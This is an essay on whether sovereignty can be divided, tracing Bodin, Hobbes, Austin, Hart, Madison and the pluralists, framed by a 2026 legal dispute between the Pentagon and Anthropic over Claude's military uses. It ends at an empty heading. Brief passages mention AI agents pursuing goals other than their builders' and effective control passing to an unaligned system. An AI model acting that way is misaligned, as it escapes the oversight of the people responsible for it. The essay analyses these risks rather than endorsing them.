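# Divided sovereignty and advanced AI: can power stay shared, or does it concentrate?

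## What sovereignty is and how it can be divided

Sovereignty is supreme authority over a political community. Under divided sovereignty, two or more bodies each hold final authority over some matters, and none can lawfully abolish the others. Jean Bodin in the sixteenth century and Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth argued that dividing supreme authority destroys it. Federalists, who favor sharing power between a central government and its member states, disagreed and pointed to working examples. Pluralists also disagreed, holding that associations such as churches, unions and cities have authority that the state never granted them. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Such systems could change how much a government or a company can do without anyone else's consent, and therefore how likely power is to stay shared.

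In early 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who has the final say on how an AI system is used. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses," but Anthropic refused to give up those two limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. He threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits or to label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, and he chose the label.

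In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different statute. Judge Lin's ruling stayed in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

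The final say over Claude's military uses might belong to the secretary, to the company that trains the model, to whichever court rules last, or to Congress, which wrote the statutes the secretary relied on. Some of these claims are about who has the right to decide, and others are about who can impose their decision in practice.

### Final authority and effective control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the core meaning of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory, where authority is the right to command and to be obeyed. A robber with a gun can make people obey but has no right to their obedience. Final authority, the legal side of sovereignty, is the recognized right to settle a question with no further appeal. Effective control is the ability to make others comply, regardless of the law.

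Legal authority and actual control are easy to confuse because the same body usually has both. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Krasner (2001) cites Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as a state that kept its international legal standing in the 1990s without effective sovereignty at home. Other governments still treated it as a sovereign state, competent to sign treaties, while its own government could not enforce its orders across much of the country. An outside power can also have control without legal authority. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union imposed institutions and personnel on eastern European states that were legally sovereign. The claim that globalization erodes sovereignty is mostly about control as well. Krasner points out that nobody disputes a government's right to police its borders, only its ability to do so.

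Claude's case has the same structure. Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model, so the Pentagon controlled the copies already delivered. Anthropic still controlled the next version, because its staff do the training. The appeals court's majority relied on Anthropic's control over the next version. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Lin had found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The two courts were applying different statutes, but part of their disagreement was about what a company that trains a model might do to a customer that depends on it.

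### Division and delegation

A body delegates power when it gives another body powers that it can lawfully take back. Delegation can look just like division for decades if the first body never takes the powers back, because the second is left to govern. But if one body could lawfully dissolve the other or reclaim its powers in a dispute, the power is only delegated.

Some powers held by the branches of one government are easier to revoke than others. Hegseth's power to designate a supply chain risk is delegated, since Congress created it by statute and can repeal it. The judicial power that checks him is more secure, because the US Constitution itself sets up a Supreme Court, and neither the president nor Congress can abolish that court by ordinary law. That protection doesn't extend to the lower federal courts, including Judge Lin's, which Congress created and could lawfully close.

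Power can also be split between levels of government. The British Parliament had an undisputed right to abolish the Greater London Council, which it did in 1986 with an ordinary act, because the council held only delegated powers. The US Congress has no such right over Pennsylvania, which holds a share of a divided authority. The United States is a federation, in which the center governs citizens directly alongside the member states. In a confederation, the center acts only through its member states, so it depends on them to carry out its decisions.

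A third way to divide sovereignty is by subject. A coastal state controls seabed mining, but not shipping, in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of ocean off its shores. In colonial-era protectorates, a major power ran foreign policy and left domestic policy to local rulers. Krasner lists both among the many arrangements that never fitted the textbook picture of one state with exclusive authority over one territory. The European Union is the largest current example. Its members are sovereign over defense, but many are not sovereign over their currencies or trade policies.

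Some scholars deny that this last description makes sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan James's argument that sovereignty is either wholly present or absent. The encyclopedia answers that bodies can differ in which matters they rule on, but each is still supreme on those matters. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides when a matter falls to two bodies, as arms exports would if one body ruled on trade and another on defense.

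The European Union is also hard to classify by the delegation test. A member can take its powers back by leaving, as Britain did in 2020, which makes the arrangement look like delegation. But a member that stays cannot reclaim individual powers, and no single member can abolish the Union's institutions. The arrangement is probably best described as a division of sovereignty that any member can leave, though a member that leaves gives up a great deal.

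The split between state and private bodies is the hardest to classify. Private contractors fight wars and nongovernmental organizations deliver welfare, both jobs that people associate with states. Swati Srivastava, a political scientist, separates an idealized sovereignty, which is indivisible and belongs to the state alone, from a lived sovereignty that public and private bodies practice together. Her *Response to Joel Ng's Review of Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* presents real sovereignty as a mixture of the two. Joel Ng's review of her book, *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics*, adds that states sometimes delegate these functions to private bodies, while in other cases private bodies take them on because the state lacks the competence or capacity.

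A military contractor fits the first description, because the government can end the contract. An AI company fits the second better, because no government lent Anthropic or OpenAI the ability to train a leading model. Still, neither company has final authority over anything. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) observes that the biggest technology firms are wealthier than most states but cannot join the United Nations or sign a peace treaty. In relation to a government, a company has effective control, plus ordinary property and contract rights that a legislature could narrow. A pluralist would object to that last point, arguing that some private authority does not come from the state.

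### Advanced AI at the end of 2026

A few US companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have the most capable AI systems, and Chinese laboratories are some months behind. Governments have powers over both groups, but some hold those powers more firmly than others. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that there is "little question that the Chinese Communist Party is in command" in China, but treats the question of who is in command in the United States as unanswered. A few companies also dominate AI hardware. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia took 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

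Much of the debate about whether advanced AI will concentrate power uses three terms. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise far faster than before. If one began inside a single laboratory, that laboratory could suddenly pull ahead of everyone else. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. A singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level.

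Each of these might lead to the next, but it doesn't have to. Rivals may catch up before a sudden lead becomes dominance. The holder of a decisive advantage may decline to use it. A singleton could in principle be created by treaty, without an intelligence explosion.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its designers or users intend. Anyone who hopes to rule with the help of AI needs it. Srivastava and Bullock note that without it, AI agents may pursue different goals from the companies or states that built them. Effective control could then pass to a system that no constitution recognizes as having authority.

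Concentration of power here means a shift of effective control to one actor or a very small group. Its opposite is a balance of power, in which no actor can dominate the rest. Because both terms are about effective control, power can concentrate without any change to a written constitution. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables the actor to acquire the power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. By that standard, a company with a very large market share is not yet an extreme case, and neither is a president who wins a fight with a supplier.

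### Three questions that people run together

Whether divided sovereignty is a coherent idea is a matter of logic and definition. The traditional case against it, which Ford (1998) summarizes in *Sovereignty*, is a deduction from the nature of the state or of law that sovereignty must be absolute, perpetual and indivisible. Ford adds that such deductions can be hard to reconcile with how states actually work. But a defender of the deduction can reply that sovereignty only looks divided in practice and that a closer look will find one supreme body, so pointing to examples of federations will not settle the dispute.

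How long divided arrangements last is a historical question. Bodin and Hobbes hoped that centralized power would keep a country orderly and stable, but Krasner writes that very centralized states have not tended to be either. If true, this undercuts their practical case for centralization but not their logical argument that sovereignty is indivisible, since an arrangement might last two centuries while one body in it quietly kept final authority. Divided sovereignty could equally be coherent in principle but rarely survive a serious quarrel.

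Whether AI changes how long such arrangements last is a separate question, and history is of limited help in answering it. The US Constitution has lasted since the eighteenth century, but throughout that time presidents have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. If AI weakens that need, as Stead and Hobbs think it could, past survival becomes a poorer guide to the future. Many confederations and power-sharing deals broke down before computers existed, so the collapse of one in the 2030s would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Stronger evidence would be a change in the rate of failure, or a cause of failure that earlier arrangements did not face.

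The phrase "AI favors concentration" also needs care, because people use it both as a forecast that advanced AI will tend to move effective control into fewer hands and as a recommendation that it should, perhaps because a single holder could avoid a reckless race. Stead and Hobbs accept the forecast but reject the recommendation, and they map the routes to extreme concentration in order to find places to block them. Somebody else might expect power to stay scattered, think that dangerous, and urge governments to concentrate it. Figures on chip sales or on the gap between laboratories are evidence only about the forecast, not about whether a single holder would govern well or who it ought to be.

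## The argument that sovereignty cannot be divided

The case against divided sovereignty came out of two civil wars. French Catholics and Protestants had been fighting on and off for fourteen years when Jean Bodin, a lawyer in the household of the king's brother, published *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576. Bodin was answering writers who put the Estates General, the assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, above the prince. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he thought such ideas pushed obedient subjects into revolt, and many Protestants were claiming a right to take up arms after the St. Bartholomew's Day Massacre of 1572. Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, as England's war between king and Parliament was ending.

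Both men preferred monarchy, but their argument doesn't depend on it. They accepted that one person, a small group or the whole people could be sovereign, but not that two of these could be sovereign at once.

### Bodin's marks of sovereignty

Bodin defines sovereignty as the "absolute and perpetual power" of a commonwealth. "Perpetual" rules out anyone whose power is only delegated. A Roman dictator could command everybody for a fixed term, but he was never sovereign, because his power went back to the people when the term ended.

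For Bodin, an "absolute" sovereign needs nobody's consent and obeys nobody's commands. He must still follow the laws of God and nature and keep his contracts with his subjects. Bodin even denies that any prince may tax his people at will. But no human court can hold the prince to these duties, and subjects may not disobey his laws in the name of justice.

To find the sovereign in a real state, Bodin looks for powers that no subject can hold in his own right. These are making law for everyone, deciding on war and peace, choosing the great officers of state, hearing final appeals, granting pardons, receiving oaths of homage, coining money and levying taxes. Judging cases doesn't qualify, since magistrates do that too, and neither does appointing minor officials.

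He then argues that the first power on the list includes all the others. Whoever can command or forbid anything can forbid others to declare war or raise a tax without permission, so anyone else who seems to hold one of those powers holds it only as long as the lawmaker allows.

This is why Bodin thinks a mixed state is a contradiction. The Greek historian Polybius had described Rome as a blend of monarchy in its consuls, aristocracy in its Senate and democracy in its people. In Bodin's view, if prince, nobles and people each make law, nobody is left to be subject to it, and each lawmaker has to take orders from the people he gives orders to. If they make law together as one body, the state is a democracy. He argues that Rome was a democracy because its consuls could not make law, declare war or spend public money, and the Senate's decisions had no force unless the people confirmed them or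 their tribunes agreed.

Bodin also considers a harder case, in which the people, the nobles and a supreme magistrate each hold different powers. The people choose officials, control spending and grant pardons. The nobles make law, levy taxes and decide on war. The magistrate receives everyone's homage and hears final appeals. Bodin replies that no such state has ever existed or could even be clearly imagined. The nobles could forbid anyone to swear homage without their permission, the magistrate could forbid anyone to obey the nobles, and the two sides would have to settle the conflict by force.

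Almost immediately, he mentions Denmark, whose king had been forced to share sovereign power with the nobility and which had not enjoyed secure peace since. This example conflicts with his claim that sovereignty cannot be shared. If the Danes did share it, then sharing is possible, and Denmark shows at most that it is dangerous.

Bodin also holds that a union of states is either an alliance of sovereigns or a single state with provinces, which rules out a federation. He counts each Swiss canton as a separate sovereign state, even though the cantons had a common treasury, common assemblies and common enemies, because no central body could make law for all their subjects.

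### Hobbes's regress

Hobbes's more general argument begins in chapter 19, where he writes that a king whose power is limited is not superior to the people who can limit it, so they are the sovereign and he is their minister. In Sparta the kings led the armies, but sovereignty lay with the ephors, the magistrates who supervised them. In chapter 20 he adds that anyone who wants to reduce a sovereign's power must submit to a greater power that can reduce it. In chapter 29 he attacks the idea that a sovereign is subject to the civil law, because that would put a judge above the sovereign, then a third power to punish the judge, and so on "continually without end."

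With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. A sovereign has no superior.
2. The law limits a body only if someone else has the right to judge whether the body broke the law and to punish it.
3. Whoever has that right over a body is its superior.
4. So a body that the law limits has a superior and is not sovereign.
5. That superior is either limited or unlimited. If it is limited, it has a superior of its own, for the same reasons.
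6. The chain of superiors cannot go on forever, and it cannot loop back so that two bodies are each other's superior.
7. So the chain ends at a body that no law limits.
8. One community cannot contain two such bodies, because each would be entitled to command the other.
9. So every political community has exactly one sovereign, and no law limits it.

Suppose two bodies each have final authority over half of a country's affairs. Neither has any right over the other's half, so neither is the unlimited body in step 9. Either some third body has delegated their powers to them, or the country has no sovereign and is really two powers observing a truce.

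Premise 2 rests on Hobbes's view that promises with no force behind them are only words. The ban on loops in premise 6 has much less support. Two bodies that each judge the other on different matters would form such a loop, and defenders of federalism begin their reply with this case. Premise 8 is closer to Bodin's argument that a prince cannot make a subject his equal, just as God could not create a second God, because two infinite beings cannot coexist.

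### The army and the treasury

The other half of the case is practical. Hobbes lets a sovereign give away some rights, including the right to coin money, which Bodin thought no prince should grant. But Hobbes holds that the army, the courts, taxation and control over what people may teach are each useless without the others. A ruler who gives up the army cannot enforce his judges' rulings, and one who gives up taxation cannot pay the army.

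Suppose a country's president has final authority over the army and its assembly has final authority over taxes. The army costs 100 million a year. When a neighbor moves troops to the border, the president orders a mobilization that will double the cost. The assembly thinks the president has invented the threat, so it votes the usual 100 million. Both have acted legally, because the president was entitled to call up the soldiers and the assembly was entitled not to pay for them.

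A court could step in. If both sides have to accept its ruling, the court has the last word on armies and taxes, and the president and the assembly never had final authority. If they don't have to accept it, the quarrel continues. The president could send soldiers to collect the money, or the assembly could wait until the unpaid soldiers went home or agreed to take its orders. Either way, one side would then control both the army and the treasury. The two sides might also settle on 150 million. Hobbes would probably call that a truce, because they could have the same quarrel next year and still have nobody to decide it.

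It's not obvious who would win. Hobbes says command of the army is enough to make its holder sovereign, which favors the president. But he also says an army is useless without the power to raise money, so the outcome depends largely on how long the president can pay the soldiers from cash in hand. We can't answer these questions about effective control by defining sovereignty.

Hobbes describes a government in which an assembly raises the money, one man commands, and both must agree with a third party to make law. People call this mixed monarchy, but he writes that it is really three independent factions. He expects it to fail sometimes because the three cannot agree on good laws, but most often because the state runs out of money.

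Hobbes would not accept giving each body its own subject matter, because the bodies can quarrel about where one subject ends and the next begins. His example is a church that rules on sin beside a government that rules on law. He holds that sin is nothing but breaking the law, so a church that decides what counts as sin also claims to decide what counts as law. A citizen then has two masters who both expect obedience on the same question.

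Hobbes blames the English Civil War on the belief that king, Lords and Commons each held part of the supreme power. Without that belief, he says, the people would never have split into opposing armies. This is a claim about what people believed, so it could be true whether or not the powers were actually divided.

### Pufendorf's irregular body

The hardest case for this school was the Holy Roman Empire, which joined several hundred German principalities, bishoprics and cities under an elected emperor. Bodin had classed it as an aristocracy with the emperor as its president. In 1667 the jurist Samuel Pufendorf, writing under an Italian pseudonym, concluded in *The Present State of Germany* that it fitted none of the standard categories of government.

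Pufendorf concluded that the Holy Roman Empire was "an Irregular Body," like a misshapen monster, somewhere between a kingdom and a league. He argued that it was not an aristocracy, because a true aristocratic senate has power over its own members, as Venice's did, and the imperial Diet had no power of life and death over the princes. It was not a limited monarchy either. Even a limited king commands all of his kingdom's forces, but the emperor had no common army and no regular revenue from the Empire, and the princes made wars and alliances without asking him. Pufendorf also denied that it was an orderly mixed state, because no one had clearly divided the powers.

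Pufendorf also thought the Holy Roman Empire was unstable, because the emperor kept trying to turn it into a proper monarchy while the princes kept trying to win full independence. He compared it to a stone at the edge of a cliff, which a small push would send down but only enormous effort could bring back up. He expected the Empire to drift toward a confederation.

This gives up much of what Bodin had claimed, because calling something a monster concedes that it exists. Pufendorf also rejected one step of the regress. Another writer had argued that the emperor must be the princes' subject because he was accountable to them. Pufendorf replied that a guardian owes his ward an account of how he has managed the property, but this does not make the ward his master. People can owe each other an account because they agreed to it. If so, premise 3 is false as it stands, or at least needs a narrower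 idea of punishment.

Pufendorf later found a way to fit the Empire back into the theory. Holland explains in *Samuel Pufendorf on Multiple Monarchy and Composite Kingdoms* that Pufendorf's *Law of Nature and Nations* (1672) compares a state to a person, who first thinks and then chooses. In this comparison, a council whose consent the ruler needs does the state's thinking. Its consent is a condition for the ruler's act of will but not part of it, so the state still has a single will and a single sovereign. The second edition of Pufendorf's book on Germany, published in 1706 after his death, no longer compared the Empire to a monster. Holland thinks there was also a political motive, since France was threatening the German lands and they needed to unite behind the emperor.

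The repair works logically, but it removes most of the theory's practical point. By the same reasoning, the president in the example above is sovereign even though the soldiers still don't get paid, because the assembly's vote is only a condition on what the president can effectively will.

### One sovereign, but which?

The English legal philosopher John Austin gave the doctrine its best-known modern form in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defines law in the strict sense as law that political superiors set for political inferiors. He treats each law as a command, which consists of a wish, a penalty for ignoring it and a resulting duty. If every law comes from a superior, then tracing the laws back must lead to someone who has no superior.

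*John Austin* (2025), a summary of his final lecture, gives his test for finding that person or group: most of the society habitually obeys the sovereign, and the sovereign does not habitually obey anyone else. Unlike Bodin, whose sovereign has a right to obedience, Austin defines final authority by who is actually obeyed, which is a kind of effective control.

It follows that no law can limit the sovereign, since the sovereign has no superior to command it. Austin classes constitutional limits on the sovereign as moral rather than legal. This means only that a sovereign's own courts will not punish it for unconstitutional conduct while it remains sovereign. Its subjects may still judge that it has broken its word and that they would be right to rebel.

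Austin's test of habitual obedience is hard to apply to a federation. Americans obey Congress on some matters and their state legislatures on others, and all of these legislatures obey the Constitution. Austin answered that sovereignty in the United States lies with the voters of all the states as a single body. But that body hardly ever issues a command, so it is odd to say that Americans habitually obey it.

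John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former vice president, started from the same doctrine but reached a different conclusion. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. Defending that declaration in the Senate the next year, Calhoun said that one might as well speak of half a square as of half a sovereignty. He argued that governments could divide powers between them, but that sovereignty had to stay whole and belonged to the people of each separate state. In his view, they had lent some powers to their state government and others to the federal government, and could take them back. A state could therefore block a federal law on its own territory and, as a last resort, leave the Union.

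Calhoun was also one of slavery's leading defenders, and his theory was most useful to the slave states. South Carolina seceded in December 1860, ten years after his death.

Abraham Lincoln answered the secessionists in July 1861 without disputing their idea of sovereignty. He defined it as a political community without a political superior. By that definition, he said, no state except Texas had ever been sovereign, and Texas had given up its sovereignty when it joined the Union.

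Austin, Calhoun and Lincoln could all have accepted the nine steps of the regress. Austin would have ended the chain at the combined voters of the states, Calhoun at the people of each state, and Lincoln at the nation as a whole. The argument concludes that there is one sovereign, but people need other means to identify it.

This is a serious weakness in a theory meant to prevent civil wars. Hobbes wanted everyone to know in advance whose word was final, but in 1861 each side thought it knew, and they disagreed. The doctrine may even have made compromise harder, because people who believe sovereignty cannot be divided have no reason to settle for a share of it. But slavery caused the war, which would probably have happened under a different legal theory too.

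### What each claim needs

Bodin and Hobbes conflate two claims. The logical claim is that divided sovereignty is incoherent, like a three-sided square. The causal claim is that dividing sovereignty leads to deadlock and war.

The logical claim depends on every premise in the regress (1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8). Because it is a deduction, counterexamples cannot refute it. When people ask where subjects have ever acknowledged such unlimited power, Hobbes answers that even if everyone in the world built their houses on sand, that would not show that they ought to. But for the same reason the claim predicts nothing, since it implies that every federation has a hidden sovereign, whether the federation stays peaceful or falls apart.

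The causal claim does without the regress. It needs four other premises:

1. Bodies that share supreme power will sooner or later disagree about something important that neither can do alone.
2. Nobody else has both the standing and the strength to settle the disagreement.
3. At least one side would then rather use force than wait or compromise.
4. A single sovereign would have avoided the fight, or would have done less harm than the fight did.

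All four are matters of fact and degree. The first is very plausible over a long enough period. The second and third will hold in some countries but not others.

Hobbes himself undermines the claim that putting all authority in one place guarantees peace. He admits in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that a sovereign assembly can disagree badly enough to start a civil war, and that when a monarch dies people may not know who should succeed him. He replies that life under an unlimited ruler, however bad, is never as bad as civil war. His only support is the remark that in long-lived commonwealths, subjects never disputed the sovereign's power. But peace could just as well be the reason for the lack of disputes.

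The two claims are also in tension. If division is impossible, it cannot cause wars. Someone who holds both claims has to say that the *belief* in division causes the wars, as Hobbes does about England, or that uncertainty about who is sovereign causes them. Both are reasonable views, but neither is evidence that division is impossible. The example of the army and the treasury fits the causal claim better, because the arrangement it describes is easy to understand and the trouble comes from what the two sides do next.

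If the causal claim alone holds, people can choose divided sovereignty, and the warning against it becomes a prediction about how long it will last. We need not assume that every federation has a hidden sovereign, and there is no proof that somebody must stand above the law. Bodin and Hobbes would still be right that a constitution should provide some way to settle disputes between its highest bodies, but it could do this without giving one of them all the power. For example, a rule could keep last year's budget in force until the two sides agree on a new one.

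Such a forecast also depends on conditions that can change. The president in the example has a reason to bargain because soldiers expect wages and the assembly controls the money. A president whose army needed very little pay, or very few soldiers, could stop bargaining even if the constitution stayed the same.

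## The argument that sovereignty can be divided

Hobbes's regress depends on the premise that the law limits a body only if someone else has the right to judge and punish it. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected that premise in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His reply addresses whether divided authority makes sense. Federalists, pluralists and, more recently, game theorists have tried to explain how it could last.

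### A rule instead of a ruler

In *Sovereign and Subject*, his chapter on Austin, Hart imagines a king, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him for years. Rex dies, and his son, Rex II, gives his first order. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying Rex II, so by Austin's test he is not yet sovereign and the order is not yet law. Actual monarchies rarely have this gap, because people already accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds and so treat his orders as law straight away. So even an absolute monarchy depends on a rule that existed before the monarch.

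The same rule can limit him. Suppose everyone in the kingdom accepts that Rex's word is law, except that he cannot provide for imprisonment without trial. Rex signs a decree that does so anyway, and the judges treat it as void. He has tried to make a law and failed, like someone who signs a will without the necessary witnesses, but he has disobeyed nobody and broken no law. Hart calls this limit a disability, meaning a lack of legal power rather than a duty. Perhaps a duty is empty unless someone can punish whoever breaks it, but a disability is effective as long as judges and officials ignore the decree.

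According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism*, Austin also objected that a legally limited sovereign would have to command himself, which nobody can do except figuratively. Hart answers that a lawmaker sets standards for a whole community, and there is no reason they shouldn't apply to him too.

The regress still has to end somewhere. In a later chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart traces the authority of a by-law made by Oxfordshire County Council. The by-law is valid because a minister's order authorized it, the order is valid because a statute authorized the minister, and the statute is valid because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. The chain ends with this last rule, which Hart calls the rule of recognition. Officials use it to identify what counts as law. Asking whether the rule itself is valid is like asking whether the standard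 meter bar in Paris is really a meter long. The rule exists because judges and other officials use it and criticize colleagues who don't.

So the chain of authority ends, as Hobbes said it must, but at a shared practice. Under that practice, different bodies can have final authority over different subjects, and a legislature can be supreme without being unlimited. For example, a parliament might be able to repeal every other body's laws but have no power over provincial borders.

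Austin's fallback was to put sovereignty in the voters. Hart points out that where nearly every adult can vote, this means most of society habitually obeys itself. One could reply that people give orders in their official capacity as voters and obey them as private individuals. But only the election rules determine when people are acting as voters, so those rules can't be orders that the voters gave. Some constitutions also limit what even an amending majority can change. Article V of the US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate from being removed without that state's consent, and West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 placed two of its articles beyond amendment.

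A more modest version of popular sovereignty survives this. The philosopher Paul Guyer describes it in *Is Sovereignty Divided Still Sovereignty?* (2021) and credits it to the historian Richard Tuck. In this version, the people are a "sleeping sovereign" who act when they adopt or amend a constitution and otherwise consent by leaving it alone. In *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty*, Morris (2000) doubts that the people can be sovereign even in this sense, since they nearly always act through intermediaries. Even if Tuck is right, a sovereign that sleeps for decades leaves the divided bodies to handle the quarrels that Bodin and Hobbes wanted a sovereign to end.

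### The ruler's need for followers

In *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), the American philosopher Jean Hampton used Hobbes's own premises to argue against him. Hobbes lets every subject keep the right to defend his own life, even against the sovereign, and only the subject can judge when his life is in danger. Each subject therefore obeys only as long as he thinks obedience keeps him safer than the alternative, and if enough subjects change their minds, the sovereign falls. *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (2012) contrasts Hobbes's official argument, which makes the subjects something like slaves to a master, with Hampton's reading of what his premises support. She thinks they support only a ruler who is the subjects' agent, with limited powers that they can withdraw.

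A sovereign also depends on people to police the streets and catch dangerous criminals, as Zenzinger explains in *Critical Notice*, a review of Hampton's book. Everyone wants the criminals caught but would rather someone else took the risk. Hobbes therefore needs people to cooperate in creating the power that is supposed to make cooperation possible. Zenzinger doubts that Hampton solves Hobbes's problem. If most people are far-sighted enough to staff a police force, there may not be enough conflict to need a sovereign. But if most are too short-sighted, the few who are prudent will struggle to control them.

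A Hobbesian can accept much of this and still say that it gives subjects very little power. A king needs soldiers, but he doesn't need any particular soldier, and a soldier who expects the others to obey will usually obey too. Hampton's argument shows that the subjects could bring down the ruler if they acted together, but not how they would manage to act together.

The economist Roger Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that even a would-be autocrat may have reason to give the supporters he most needs the power to remove him. A leader who has just won power is tempted not to pay the people who fought for him. They can foresee this, so they hesitate to fight. In Myerson's model, a leader whom nobody can check attracts only limited support. He does better by gathering his supporters into a court, where they can see how he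 treats each of them and can bring him down if he cheats. This protects the people at court, but they may be happy for him to rob everyone else.

### Governments inside governments

Johannes Althusius, a German jurist, answered Bodin in his *Politica* of 1603. In his account, families form guilds, families and guilds form cities, cities form provinces, and cities and provinces form a commonwealth, each by agreement. The members of the commonwealth are therefore cities and provinces, which keep their own officials and run their own affairs. The king only administers powers that belong to the whole association. If he becomes a tyrant, officials whom Althusius called ephors may resist or remove him.

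Althusius still agreed with Bodin that supreme authority is indivisible, and gave it to the associated people as a whole. He added the idea of a state whose parts are older than the state and can act without it. Ludolf Hugo, another German jurist, went further in a 1661 study of the Holy Roman Empire. He described a "double government," a state made up of states, in which the Empire looked after common concerns while each territory governed itself through a prince with powers of his own. Hugo distinguished this from a league, which has no real government above its members, and from a province whose governor the center appoints. He still ranked the territories below the Empire. But no emperor could lawfully dismiss a prince the way a king dismisses a governor, so the princes seem to have held their powers in their own right rather than by delegation from the emperor.

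Opponents of the proposed US Constitution said that it would absorb the states. In Federalist 39, published in January 1788, James Madison tested on five points whether the Constitution was "federal", a word that then meant roughly what "confederal" means now.

- The people of each state would ratify the Constitution separately, which was federal.
- The House of Representatives would draw its power from the people and the Senate from the states, while the method of choosing a president mixed the two.
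- The new government would act directly on individuals, which was national.
- Its powers would cover only listed subjects, which was federal. The states would keep "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over everything else.
- Amendments would need more than a national majority but less than the consent of every state, so they were neither wholly national nor wholly federal.

Madison concluded that the Constitution was "a composition of both" national and federal government. He also conceded that a court set up under the national government would decide disputes about the boundary between national and state power, because without one the two sides would end up fighting. That seems to give the national government the final say. Madison answered that the court would have to decide impartially, by the Constitution's rules, but a Hobbesian would object that no one could enforce that requirement.

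Two bodies can each be the other's superior without contradiction, though the regress argument also assumed that they cannot. Two shopkeepers, for example, could each own the building in which the other trades. Each could then evict the other, and neither would be the landlord of both buildings. Madison's constitution contains many such arrangements. The president can veto a bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, and Congress can also remove the president for serious crimes. *The Classic Concept* quotes Madison's reasoning in Federalist 51: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," so that the branches are "the means of keeping each other in their proper places."

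For divided power to work, officials need a reason to expose each other's abuses. The political scientist Jenna Bednar, in *The Madisonian Scheme to Control the National Government* (2002), explains why Madison came to want separate elections for each branch. In a parliamentary government, a member who reveals a colleague's abuses may lose his own seat when voters punish the party. Separate elections let voters keep their representative and vote out the president. Bednar finds that the national branches check each other well when their interests conflict, but sometimes all of them gain by taking power from the states. Voters can't easily stop this, because they don't vote separately on how much power each level of government should have. She thinks courts can partly prevent it, though Madison doubted that judges would be strong enough.

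In Federalist 46, Madison ultimately relied on force to protect the states' authority. He estimated that the country could support a national army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, which would face nearly half a million armed citizens in militias, led by officers they had chosen and organized by state governments. Before any fighting, states could refuse to cooperate with federal officials, and neighboring states could join in. The states would have had the same final authority on paper without the militias, but Madison evidently thought they needed effective control as well.

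### Authority the state did not grant

Pluralists objected that federalists still thought only about governments. John Neville Figgis, an Anglican priest and historian, wrote *Churches in the Modern State* (1913) partly in response to a lawsuit. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland merged with another church. A small minority refused and claimed all of the Free Church's property. In 1904 the House of Lords, acting as Britain's highest court, ruled for the minority on the ground that the majority had abandoned the founders' doctrines. Figgis thought the judges had treated a living society like a trust fund with fixed terms. In his view a church, a union or a college has a life of its own, which the state recognizes but does not create.

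What happened next was less helpful to Figgis. The minority had far more buildings than it could use, so in 1905 Parliament passed a law to share out the property. An admirer of Austin could point out that a legislature had settled a dispute between two religious bodies. Figgis never denied that the state should keep the peace between groups and hold them to basic justice, but that role also gives the state a good deal of say over what the groups may do.

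Harold Laski, an English political theorist, went further in *Studies in the Problem of Sovereignty* (1917). He argued that a state competes with churches, unions and other associations for people's loyalty, and that nobody can know in advance which will win. A wartime strike in South Wales illustrates this. In July 1915 about 200,000 miners stopped work, although the government had declared the strike illegal. The government couldn't fine or jail them all and it needed the coal, so ministers gave in to most of their demands within about a week.

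This is a strong case against Austin, who defined the sovereign by who is actually obeyed. It is weaker against Bodin, because the strike was still illegal and the miners had no recognized right to overrule Parliament. Laski had shown that effective control was divided, but showing that sovereignty was divided also requires arguing that the miners' union had a right to its members' obedience that Parliament could not take away. Laski moved toward Marxism in the 1930s and came to think that his pluralism had missed how far the state served the owners of capital.

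### A union that was neither a state nor anarchy

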